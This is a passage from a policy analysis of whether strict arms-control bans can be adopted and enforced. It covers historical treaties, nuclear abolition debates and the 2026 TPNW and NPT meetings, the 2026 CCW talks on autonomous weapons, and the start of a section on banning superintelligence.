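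| NPT, 1968 | For members without nuclear weapons | Partly | Yes | Yes* | Since 1970 |
| Missile defence treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed* | Until 2002 |
| Freeze on long-range missiles, 1972 | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Five years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed* | Since 1975 |
| Anti-satellite talks, 1978–79 | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, after amendments | No military rivalry involved | Yes | Yes | Since 1989 |
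| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | 1988–2019 |
| START, 1991 | Yes* | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | 1994–2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | Since 1997 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Not in force | Yes* | None |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes* | Since 1999; five members have left |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | Partly | No | Yes | Disputed* | Since 2010; one member has left |

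If the feasibility objection is right, no measure will be strict, adopted by rivals and effective all at once. Four appear to be all three: the Washington Naval Treaty, the INF Treaty, START and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A sceptic can dispute each case on at least two grounds, arguing that the rivals had already made peace or that the weapons had lost their value. But the objection holds only if the sceptic is right about all four. If the sceptic had a 70% chance of being right about each one, and the four disputes were independent, the chance of being right about all of them would be 24%. The true figure would be higher because the disputes are not fully independent, since an easing of hostility is part of the sceptic's case each time.

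The cases fit the milder claim, that stronger bans are harder to adopt, much better. Governments readily adopted the balloon ban, the Kellogg-Briand Pact and the missile freeze, which changed little at the time. Three strict measures failed or never took effect because a major power would not agree. The landmine and cluster munitions bans were adopted without the largest military powers.

The table does not give a reliable success rate. Eight of its measures were strict and involved the main rivals, and between zero and five of those were both adopted and effective, depending on how one settles the disputed entries. The list also consists of well-known cases rather than a random sample. Adding the failed talks of the 1920s and 1930s on armies and air forces would lower the rate, and counting the London naval treaties separately from the Washington treaty could raise it.

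The cases also influenced one another. The London treaties extended the Washington limits, and the landmine campaign helped inspire the ban on cluster munitions. Failures can spread too. Once Japan decided to leave the Washington Naval Treaty, the London limits could not last long, so treating the two as separate failures would count one political change twice.

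## Nuclear weapons: abolition, partial limits and the treaty without nuclear-armed members

The INF Treaty and START left the United States and Russia each with thousands of nuclear weapons to fall back on if the other cheated. Abolition would remove that fallback, so the success of those treaties is only weak evidence that governments would accept abolition or that it would last.

### Whether disarmed states would stay disarmed

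In *A world without nuclear weapons* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling doubted that abolition would make the world safer even if every government agreed to it. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented and used them before the Second World War ended. Governments cannot unlearn how to build them, so Schelling thought the useful question was how many weapons a government could make and how quickly. The United States took about five years to make its first two bombs, and he guessed that India might need a few weeks.

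After abolition, the former nuclear powers would still have their engineers and laboratories, and some might have hidden plutonium. Schelling estimated that enough for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, and that only a whistle-blower was likely to expose it. He thought a responsible government would keep such material for a crisis, because it would have to assume that others had done the same. He predicted that governments would have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". If war seemed likely, each side would rush to rebuild its weapons, and the first to finish could bomb its rival's nuclear facilities or demand surrender.

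Schelling thought drastic cuts to nuclear arsenals made sense. He objected to the last step, from a few weapons to none, because states without weapons that could survive an attack would be more tempted to strike first.

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that governments would eliminate their nuclear weapons only after much else had changed. They would have to stop believing that a few bombs can win a war, and agree on a swift conventional response to violators. The United States and Russia, which he considered the only countries able to hide enough material, would have to be on much better terms. These changes would also make a race to rearm less likely.

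This reply makes abolition look more stable but also harder to reach. If disarmament has to wait until the United States and Russia have settled their disputes, Gray's paradox applies, and nobody can say when that will happen. Better relations might not last either. Finland and Poland left the landmine ban when Russia came to seem more dangerous, and Schelling estimated that a former nuclear power might rebuild a bomb in weeks.

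Even if Schelling was right that a disarmed world would be more prone to war, he may have been wrong to prefer the present one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's arsenals carry a 0.5% chance each year of a war that kills 500 million people, while a disarmed world carries a 3% chance each year of a war that kills 20 million, some of them with hastily built bombs. The expected toll is 2.5 million deaths a year with the arsenals and 600,000 without them. But if a war in the disarmed world killed 100 million, the expected toll there would be 3 million a year, and Schelling's preference would be right. Nobody knows the real probabilities and death tolls well enough to settle the matter.

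### The 2007 appeal

The debate that Schelling joined had begun with *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007), written by two former secretaries of state, a former defence secretary and a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. They accepted that nuclear deterrence had been essential during the Cold War but thought it was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". They argued that new nuclear states lacked the safeguards that the United States and the Soviet Union had developed over decades, partly by learning from mistakes they had survived, and that terrorists with a bomb might not be deterrable.

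They proposed that governments cut every arsenal substantially, eliminate short-range weapons, bring the nuclear test ban into force, stop producing plutonium and enriched uranium for bombs, and change how they deployed their weapons so that leaders had more time to check a warning. They argued that other countries would not see these steps as fair or urgent without the goal, and that nobody would see the goal as realistic without the steps.

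Each step of the programme would reduce the danger somewhat even if the world never reached zero nuclear weapons, so the programme avoids the choice that the feasibility objection poses. A critic could accept the steps and drop the goal, as Schelling more or less did. He suspected that some of the movement's leaders also wanted only the steps.

Kelleher (2019), in *Stability at Low Numbers*, credits the article with reviving the debate and prompting similar calls from politicians abroad. President Barack Obama endorsed the goal in Prague in April 2009. But the United States has still not ratified the test ban, and governments have never negotiated a treaty to stop producing bomb material. Even Shultz and colleagues, the best-known American abolitionists, did not want their own country to disarm first. Their January 2010 article, "How to Protect our Nuclear Deterrent", argued for keeping American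 weapons reliable as long as other countries had them.

### A ban written without the nuclear powers

Countries without nuclear weapons could act sooner because they had nothing to dismantle. NTI's *Risky Business* traces the TPNW to a decade-long campaign by these countries, ICAN and other groups to draw attention to what nuclear explosions do to people. Established forums, including the NPT's review conferences, worked by consensus, which gave the nuclear powers a veto. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly instead called a conference that could adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote.

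Campaigners for the treaty expected the nuclear powers to stay out and went ahead anyway. They wanted a clear rule first and hoped it would gradually make nuclear weapons harder to justify, as the landmine ban seemed to have done for landmines. If they had needed American or Russian consent, they would have had to accept a much weaker text or wait indefinitely.

The TPNW also forbids its members to use nuclear weapons, threaten to use them, help anyone else acquire them or host another country's weapons. Under the treaty's text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a nuclear-armed state may join before it disarms. It must then take its weapons out of service immediately and destroy them by a deadline. Members later set the deadline at ten years, with up to five more for unexpected difficulties, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

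That schedule is demanding but technically possible. A country with 5,000 warheads would have to scrap 500 a year, and the United States dismantled more than 1,000 a year for much of the 1990s. Proving that none were left would be harder, and the treaty does not yet include a way to deal with the problem of hidden plutonium that Schelling raised.

The treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first Review Conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Another 46 countries came as observers, according to Perera's *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (2026), up from 31 at the previous meeting in March 2025. The conference's South African president, Xolisa Mabhongo, said the idea of keeping nuclear weapons forever without using them "defies credibility".

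The delegates adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. They also made the treaty's group of scientific advisers permanent, according to Perera. In her message *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), ICAN's director, Parke, describes the aid mechanism as voluntary and mentions a plan to recruit more members.

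BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), a brief by a British think tank, had argued that victim assistance and the clean-up of contaminated land would be a key test of the treaty's progress. It also warned that too much focus on procedure could delay real help. By that standard the conference was a modest success, since the members created a way to arrange help but no dependable source of money. None of the nine decisions will remove a warhead, and the members could reach consensus partly because no voting member had warheads to give up, which fits the argument of Downs and colleagues about shallow agreements.

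### Money, norms and allies

Supporters expect the ban to put indirect pressure on the nuclear powers through investors, public opinion and allied governments. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, six months after the treaty was adopted. But Norway's state fund had begun excluding such companies in 2006, before the treaty existed. Other investors can buy the shares, and the companies earn their money from government contracts. By ICAN's own estimate, the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on these weapons in 2024, 11% more than the year before. Divestment may add to the stigma, but there is little sign that it has slowed a weapons programme.

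The evidence that the treaty has strengthened norms is a little better. In June 2022, after Russia had made nuclear threats over Ukraine, the treaty's members condemned nuclear threats by any country. That November the G20, which includes the United States, Russia and China, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners say the treaty influenced that wording, but China and India had their own reasons to warn Russia. The taboo against using nuclear weapons is also much older than the treaty. Schelling counted about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them.

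In 2023 the treaty's members went further and declared that the five nuclear powers in the NPT were breaching their duty to disarm. Project Ploughshares' *An indictment of non-compliance* calls the consensus behind this declaration extraordinary. The accusation embarrasses the nuclear powers somewhat but has not led them to change their policies.

American allies briefly moved closer to the ban by observing its members' meetings. The Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* lists Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Sweden among the observers at the first meeting in 2022. Germany said there that it could not join the treaty because membership would conflict with NATO's nuclear deterrence. Germany observed again in 2023 but did not attend in 2025. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO.

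Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attacks, declined to observe the 2026 nuclear disarmament conference. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said that a world without nuclear weapons required the involvement of the countries that have them (News On Japan, *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*). His argument is the feasibility objection, made by a government that relies on American weapons. Japan prefers measures that the nuclear powers might tolerate, and in the same week the UN adopted a non-binding abolition resolution that Japan had led (*U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

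Opinion in Tokyo may even be moving the other way. The campaigner Akira Kawasaki, in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026) ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them"), describes a debate about revising Japan's long-standing principles to let the United States bring nuclear weapons into the country. The war in Ukraine and China's build-up seem to have influenced allied governments far more than the treaty has.

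### The treaties that include the nuclear powers

Partial limits have not fared well lately either. New START, signed in 2010, capped American and Russian deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each and let each country inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would respect the caps. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

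Russia had offered to observe New START's caps for another year. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that Russian and Chinese diplomats were still urging the United States to consider the offer that spring. The United States wanted talks that included China, but China's envoy said his country had "no interest" in them and accused the United States of trying to shift its responsibility onto others. In December the Arms Control Association was still calling on the United States and Russia to resume sustained talks.

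In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) proposes that all five nuclear powers in the NPT freeze their long-range missile launchers and bombers at current numbers. Other countries can count most of these by satellite, so a freeze would be easier to verify than abolition. But a freeze would keep China well behind the United States and Russia, so China is unlikely to accept it.

The NPT Review Conference ended without agreement in May 2026, after four weeks of talks. The previous two had also failed, in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. This time the main dispute was about Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The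 conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

That text was already weak. It had shrunk from 13 pages to eight in four weeks and, according to the United Nations, had lost its references to a successor to New START, no first use of nuclear weapons and a halt in producing bomb material. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments. Kimball adds that they would not even promise to pursue discussions on an "urgent" basis.

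The five seem simply to have been unwilling to promise urgent talks. Fear that a rival would cheat cannot explain their refusal, because such a promise would not have exposed any of them to attack. The text asked for little more than dialogue, yet governments could not agree on it, mostly because of a war that had nothing to do with how strict the disarmament language was. This is also a problem for critics of strict bans, who usually assume that governments can at least agree on weak measures.

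Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes a more hopeful precedent from 1985, when American and Soviet diplomats cooperated to get an agreed text even though the superpowers' arsenals were near their peak and Israel had recently bombed a reactor in Iraq. The NPT still binds its members, who will next review it in 2031.

### South Africa's six bombs

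South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its white minority government had six bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered their destruction. Engineers had taken them apart by the time the country joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk first revealed in March 1993 that the bombs had existed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then checked the records and the uranium and found no sign that anything was missing.

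South Africa showed that a government can give up a finished nuclear arsenal, but it had unusually good reasons to do so. It had built the bombs out of fear of Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa. By 1990 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending and the government wanted to escape its international isolation. Some historians add that it did not want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress. None of its enemies in the region had nuclear weapons, so it did not need a rival to disarm as well.

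Checking six bombs is also much easier than checking thousands. If inspectors' estimate of a country's bomb material could be off by 1%, South Africa could have hidden only a small fraction of the material for one bomb, while a country with 5,000 warheads could hide enough for 50.

South Africa kept the enriched uranium from its bombs, under inspection, so it retained part of what Schelling called a mobilisation base. It has not tried to rebuild them in the 35 years since. This is only slight evidence against his prediction, because South Africa has not faced the kind of crisis he had in mind.

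Ukraine's experience discourages disarmament. It inherited Soviet warheads when the Soviet Union broke up and sent them to Russia by 1996, after Russia, the United States and Britain had promised to respect its borders. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine never had a working arsenal. Even so, a leader asked to disarm today will probably think of Russia's invasion before South Africa's example. The attacks on Iran, which had no bomb, are likely to reinforce the belief that a state without nuclear weapons is easier to attack.

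### Which half of the objection is stronger

For abolition, the claim that strict measures are infeasible is the stronger half of the objection. No nuclear-armed state has joined the TPNW in the nine years since its adoption. In May, the five nuclear-armed states that had promised in the NPT to pursue disarmament would not commit to urgent talks on it. South Africa disarmed when it no longer faced the threat it had armed against, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states is in that position now. Abolition could become feasible if relations among the United States, Russia and China improved a great deal, but the TPNW seems unlikely to bring about that improvement.

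The other half, that feasible measures are ineffective, is true of the TPNW's effect on arsenals so far, but not of nuclear limits in general. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Perera puts the current total at about 12,200, a fall of more than 80%. The end of the Cold War explains much of this, but the INF Treaty and START also committed Washington and Moscow to cuts that each could verify. The remaining warheads could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and the total is expected to grow. That is a reason to want new limits between the two countries, since such limits are more likely than abolition and have worked before.

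## Autonomous weapons: consensus talks and the choice between a weak text and a treaty without major powers

Nuclear disarmament would require nine governments to dismantle weapons they have had for years. When diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, few armies had any, so most governments could have accepted a ban without scrapping anything. Twelve years later, diplomats are still arguing over whether to negotiate a treaty, and armies have begun to use the weapons.

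### Talks by consensus

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, and then set up a formal group of experts. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2021 the experts could not agree on a substantive report. SIPRI attributes much of that failure to Russia, India and Cuba. In 2023 the members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations record of the decision, but left open what kind of instrument it would be.

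CCW members adopt a text by consensus, without a vote, if nobody objects when the chair asks. A government with doubts can let the text pass by staying silent, but any one of the 128 parties can block it by objecting. The rule applies to the agenda, the experts' instructions, their report and any treaty they draft, so an opponent can stop a treaty at any of these stages. An opponent can also demand changes without offering anything in return, because the supporters get nothing if it objects.

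Governments have a reason to tolerate the consensus rule. A weapons treaty does little if the states with the weapons stay out, and the major powers are more willing to join a forum where nobody can outvote them. But the CCW has produced no new protocol since 2003, when states agreed on one about clearing up unexploded munitions.

WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the experts' draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during the first week of a session in March 2026. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a United Nations meeting. Before that, American and Russian delegates weakened or deleted provisions that most others supported, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Løvold works for Lex International,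 which campaigns for a treaty, but he reports on the talks in more detail than most journalists.

### The review conference of November 2026

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft binding protocol that year. They did not say which weapons it should ban. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee handling the question, then suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028.

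On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW to begin negotiations on "an instrument". The five votes against came from Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The vote overstates support for a treaty, because a government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could also vote for an "instrument". Midway through the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, Jurist reports.

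The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia held it up on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes. Delegates carried on informally. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) traces how the proposed task for the experts shrank over the week:

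- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
- By Friday afternoon, the proposal was a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law.
- That night, it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text said "negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

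Accounts differ on who blocked the stronger text. The Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), attributes the collapse to Russian objections. Jurist and Løvold also blame the United States, although Løvold says Russia refused the final wordings. According to Politico, as summarised in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, but two EU diplomats said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. These accounts are compatible, because Russia's objections were enough to stop the text and the other countries never had to show whether they would have blocked it. The American vote in October suggests that the United States might have done so.

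The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines and prefers to let each state set its own controls under the laws of war, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons and that any talks must respect states' defence interests. Its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Neither government relied mainly on the feasibility objection, since a state could hold either position even if it trusted every other state to keep a ban.

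The seven countries' proposal was also not especially strict, as it named no weapon to prohibit. Its opponents refused to start negotiating any binding text. This makes it harder to argue that campaigners failed because they asked for too much.

#### What "elaborate" commits governments to

Under the adopted mandate, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028 and report back. The instrument need not be binding or prohibit anything, and members do not have to adopt it. No government has to stop building or using autonomous weapons in the meantime.

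It still goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. The verb "elaborate" matters less than campaigners suggest, because UN committees have "elaborated" binding treaties before. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention in 2024. Unlike that committee, however, the CCW's experts do not know whether they are writing a convention.

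Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted a treaty softened their position in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. If Russia expected this fear to make them accept almost any text, it had no reason to compromise.

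### Why critics think a ban would fail

Autonomous weapons are cheap to make from parts anyone can buy. Zając (2022), in *Beyond Deadlock*, points out that a terrorist could already build a crude one by strapping a bomb with a timer to a delivery drone that follows a programmed route. He opposes a blanket ban, but this argument applies to almost any rule, because a treaty among governments will not stop private individuals from building such weapons.

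Verification is harder still. Inspectors can count missiles and measure battleships, but the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be only software. With the same camera and processor, a drone can wait for a pilot's command or attack whatever matches a stored image. If inspectors find a program that requires human approval, the drone's owner can load a different one after they leave, so switching to banned weapons might take minutes. Inspectors who read the code closely would also learn how the weapon recognises targets, which would help an enemy to fool it. Other governments would also struggle to detect a violation after an attack, because the wreckage does not show whether a person approved the strike.

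The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy in 2013. Armies would record the sensor data and the operator's commands for each attack and keep the recordings secret, but give an international body a digital fingerprint of each one. The body could later ask to see a recording and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This would help an innocent government clear itself, but a guilty one could leave the recorder off, and others would then have to prove that an unrecorded attack had taken place.

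Governments have not agreed on what a ban would cover. In 2018 China told the CCW that the concern was weapons that nobody could stop once activated and that learned in ways their makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict almost nothing. Zając counts Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, as autonomous. By his definition, a complete ban would outlaw a weapon that several countries already own.

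The same confusion affects reports from current wars. Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) describes growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. ABC News says that activists know of only a few cases in which drones chose their own targets, and that armies have not yet deployed such drones widely. Most military drones still have a human pilot, so ABC's description is probably closer to the truth by the usual definition of "autonomous".

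Even limited use has shown why armies want autonomy. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. A drone that can finish the attack by itself doesn't need that link. Ukrainian and Russian forces also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, but each still needs a pilot. Autonomy could let one soldier direct dozens of drones. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to Stanciuc, a month before American diplomats resisted binding rules in Geneva.

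### Narrower bans and human control

Many supporters of a treaty propose to ban only some autonomous weapons. In 2021 a group of ten mostly Latin American governments proposed to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons that target people, and those that are too unpredictable or too hard to oversee (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to limit where, for how long and against which targets armies may use the rest. In an August paper, the ICRC (2026) argued that the risks will be "far harder to contain" once armies have deployed the weapons widely.

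A ban on targeting people would make an autonomous weapon's task easier. It can identify a tank without judging the crew's intentions, but a soldier may be surrendering or badly wounded, and attacking him would then be a crime. Zając expected armies to give up little by accepting this rule, because he thought most of the advantage of autonomous weapons would come from destroying equipment. The war in Ukraine has weakened that argument, since both armies now use small drones to hunt individual soldiers, and by many estimates drones cause most of the casualties.

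The rule would also be difficult to check, since an army could switch a drone's targets from vehicles to people by changing a setting. A minimum size would be easier to check, because inspectors can weigh a drone. It would also rule out the smallest drones, which are the most useful for killing individuals and the easiest to smuggle. But inspectors would still have to find out whether a small drone was autonomous. A ban on all small armed drones, piloted or not, would avoid that problem, but Ukraine and Russia rely on them too heavily to agree.

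Other proposals would require a person to keep meaningful control over each use of force. Armies could build this into their training and legal reviews without admitting inspectors, but it is hard to define how much control is enough. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target once a minute, the operator has three seconds to judge each attack. A treaty could require more time or fewer drones per person, but a losing army would be tempted to ignore the limit, much as navies dropped their limits on submarine warfare in both world wars.

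Russell and other campaigners accept that a ban would not stop a terrorist from modifying a few drones in a garage, but argue that the greater danger comes from factories that could produce millions of autonomous weapons for anyone who can pay. A government would find it hard to hide an industry of that size, and arms companies would risk their reputations and licences by breaking a ban. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention did not make poison gas impossible to produce, but governments destroyed their stockpiles.

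This is a good reply to Ackerman's claim that low barriers make any ban useless. It is less convincing when factories already mass-produce armed drones. Ukraine alone made more than a million drones in 2024, and a maker of piloted drones could add autonomy with a software update or a small circuit board. A limit on production would have been more effective before armies began buying drones by the hundred thousand.

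### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite the CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers to show that governments can ban a weapon before they use it widely. The protocol, adopted in October 1995, prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. More than 100 states have joined, including China, Russia and the United States.

Sweden and Switzerland called for a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, and the Red Cross spent years gathering medical evidence. The United States opposed the idea until 1995. That year it was close to buying a laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes that spring. In September the Pentagon renounced weapons designed to blind, and governments agreed on the protocol the next month. By then armies had developed the weapons but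 had not widely deployed them.

Governments gave up little by agreeing to the protocol on blinding lasers. Armies had other ways to put a soldier out of action, and the protocol does not forbid states to develop or make the weapons. It also allows lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, and it does not cover blindness that such lasers cause by accident. The thought of thousands of young veterans blinded for life had also appalled the public.

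Since then, nobody has confirmed any use in battle of a laser designed to blind, but there have been suspicious incidents. In 2018, the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of injuring two American airmen's eyes with a laser. The protocol has no inspectors, so the accusation led only to a diplomatic protest and a Chinese denial. Armies might have shown the same restraint without a treaty, because bullets are cheaper and work in fog.

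The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that the protocol banning blinding lasers is a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers offered few unique advantages, and the ban covered a narrow, easily described kind of weapon. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and states were already using it because it gave them advantages they could not easily get in other ways. The war in Ukraine has since strengthened her argument by showing what those advantages are.

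She is right about a ban on all autonomous weapons, but the protocol is a better model for a narrow one. Governments banned lasers designed to blind people and kept lasers for other uses. They could similarly ban autonomous weapons that target people and keep those that attack ships and radars. The comparison fails where a narrow ban would make armies give up weapons they value highly, as it now would with small anti-personnel drones.

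### Zając's middle options

Zając argues that campaigners have held up easier rules by insisting on a complete ban. He thinks governments could quickly agree never to give an autonomous weapon control of nuclear arms, to keep machines out of higher command posts, and to treat autonomous weapons in private hands as seriously as explosives. He would add renewable temporary bans on autonomous weapons that are very small, target people or keep learning during combat. Governments could then drop a ban if machines became able to comply with the laws of war.

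Some evidence supports the first of these. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was easy because neither man wanted to hand that decision to a machine. Zając's theory that campaigners are the main obstacle looks weaker after November 2026, when Russia would not accept the words "prohibitions and restrictions" even when they referred to no particular weapon.

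Zając also proposes regional bans, modelled on the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Africa. Of the roughly forty countries that had endorsed a ban by 2022, 13 were in Latin America and only four in Europe. Neighbours that accepted the same limit would avoid an arms race with one another, and outside powers might help enforce it to keep the weapons from spreading. Zając admits that enforcement would be much harder than for nuclear weapons, and that a regional ban could not protect members from a country outside the region. He would consider even a ban that failed after 20 years worthwhile, because the region would have skipped the early and least reliable models.

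The Latin American governments would give up little at present, since few of them expect a major war. So far they have focused on a global treaty. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries jointly called for one at a meeting in Costa Rica in February 2023.

His other fallback is a promise not to use autonomous weapons first. States could still build the weapons and keep them ready, so a rival that cheated would not gain a decisive lead, and inspectors would have no banned weapons to search for. That makes the promise more acceptable to the major powers than disarmament. But violations would be harder to identify than the use of a nuclear weapon, because observers often cannot tell whether a drone had a pilot. A state could break the promise and claim that a person had approved the attack, or it might respond to a violation that never took place.

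### Three routes to an agreement

Governments that want rules can keep working in the CCW, negotiate a treaty elsewhere or settle for voluntary promises.

| Route | Likely members | Likely content | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | The major military powers, if they consent | Binding, but mostly a restatement of existing law | An objection from any party |
| Treaty through the General Assembly or a separate conference | Many of the 98 states open to binding rules, probably without Russia, the United States or Israel | Bans on some classes of weapon and duties of human control | Too few governments willing to go ahead without the major powers |
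| Voluntary declaration | The United States and many allies, judging by the 2023 declaration | Testing, training and legal review | Very little, but governments can ignore it |

The United States launched the best-known voluntary text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Those that endorse it are expected to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't ban any weapons. Its first version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version left that out. The declaration may help armies that already try to avoid accidents have fewer of them.

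Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argued for leaving the CCW, and the November result has given that proposal new supporters. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 (United Nations, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). It could call a conference that decides by vote, as it did for the ban on nuclear weapons. A group of willing governments could also negotiate a treaty on their own, as Canada and its partners did for landmines.

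States may also be able to use the CCW itself, because Article 8 lets a majority of the parties, at least 65, call a negotiating conference open to all states. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), 66 parties had said by August that they were ready to negotiate, which would be just enough if all of them chose this route. But Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original Convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could claim a veto there too.

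A treaty outside the CCW could be much stricter, because the states most opposed to it would not be drafting it. It would also not bind most of the armies developing the weapons. It could still close some export markets and make it harder for members to buy from companies in Turkey, Israel or the United States. Countries near Russia would have good reason to stay out, having just left the landmine ban because of Russia.

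Supporters could also let the experts finish in 2028 and then take the text elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Within days its supporters brought the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, but Russia and the United States are still not parties. If the same thing happens with autonomous weapons, supporters will start with a finished draft, but it will probably be weak and full of concessions to governments that then refuse to join. Supporters will have to decide whether to reopen it.

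## AGI and superintelligence: whether a ban could be both adopted and enforced

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so governments could still ban it before it exists, whereas a few armies already had autonomous weapons when diplomats first discussed them. Governments would have no arsenals to scrap, but they would have to give up the wealth and military power they expect from more capable AI.

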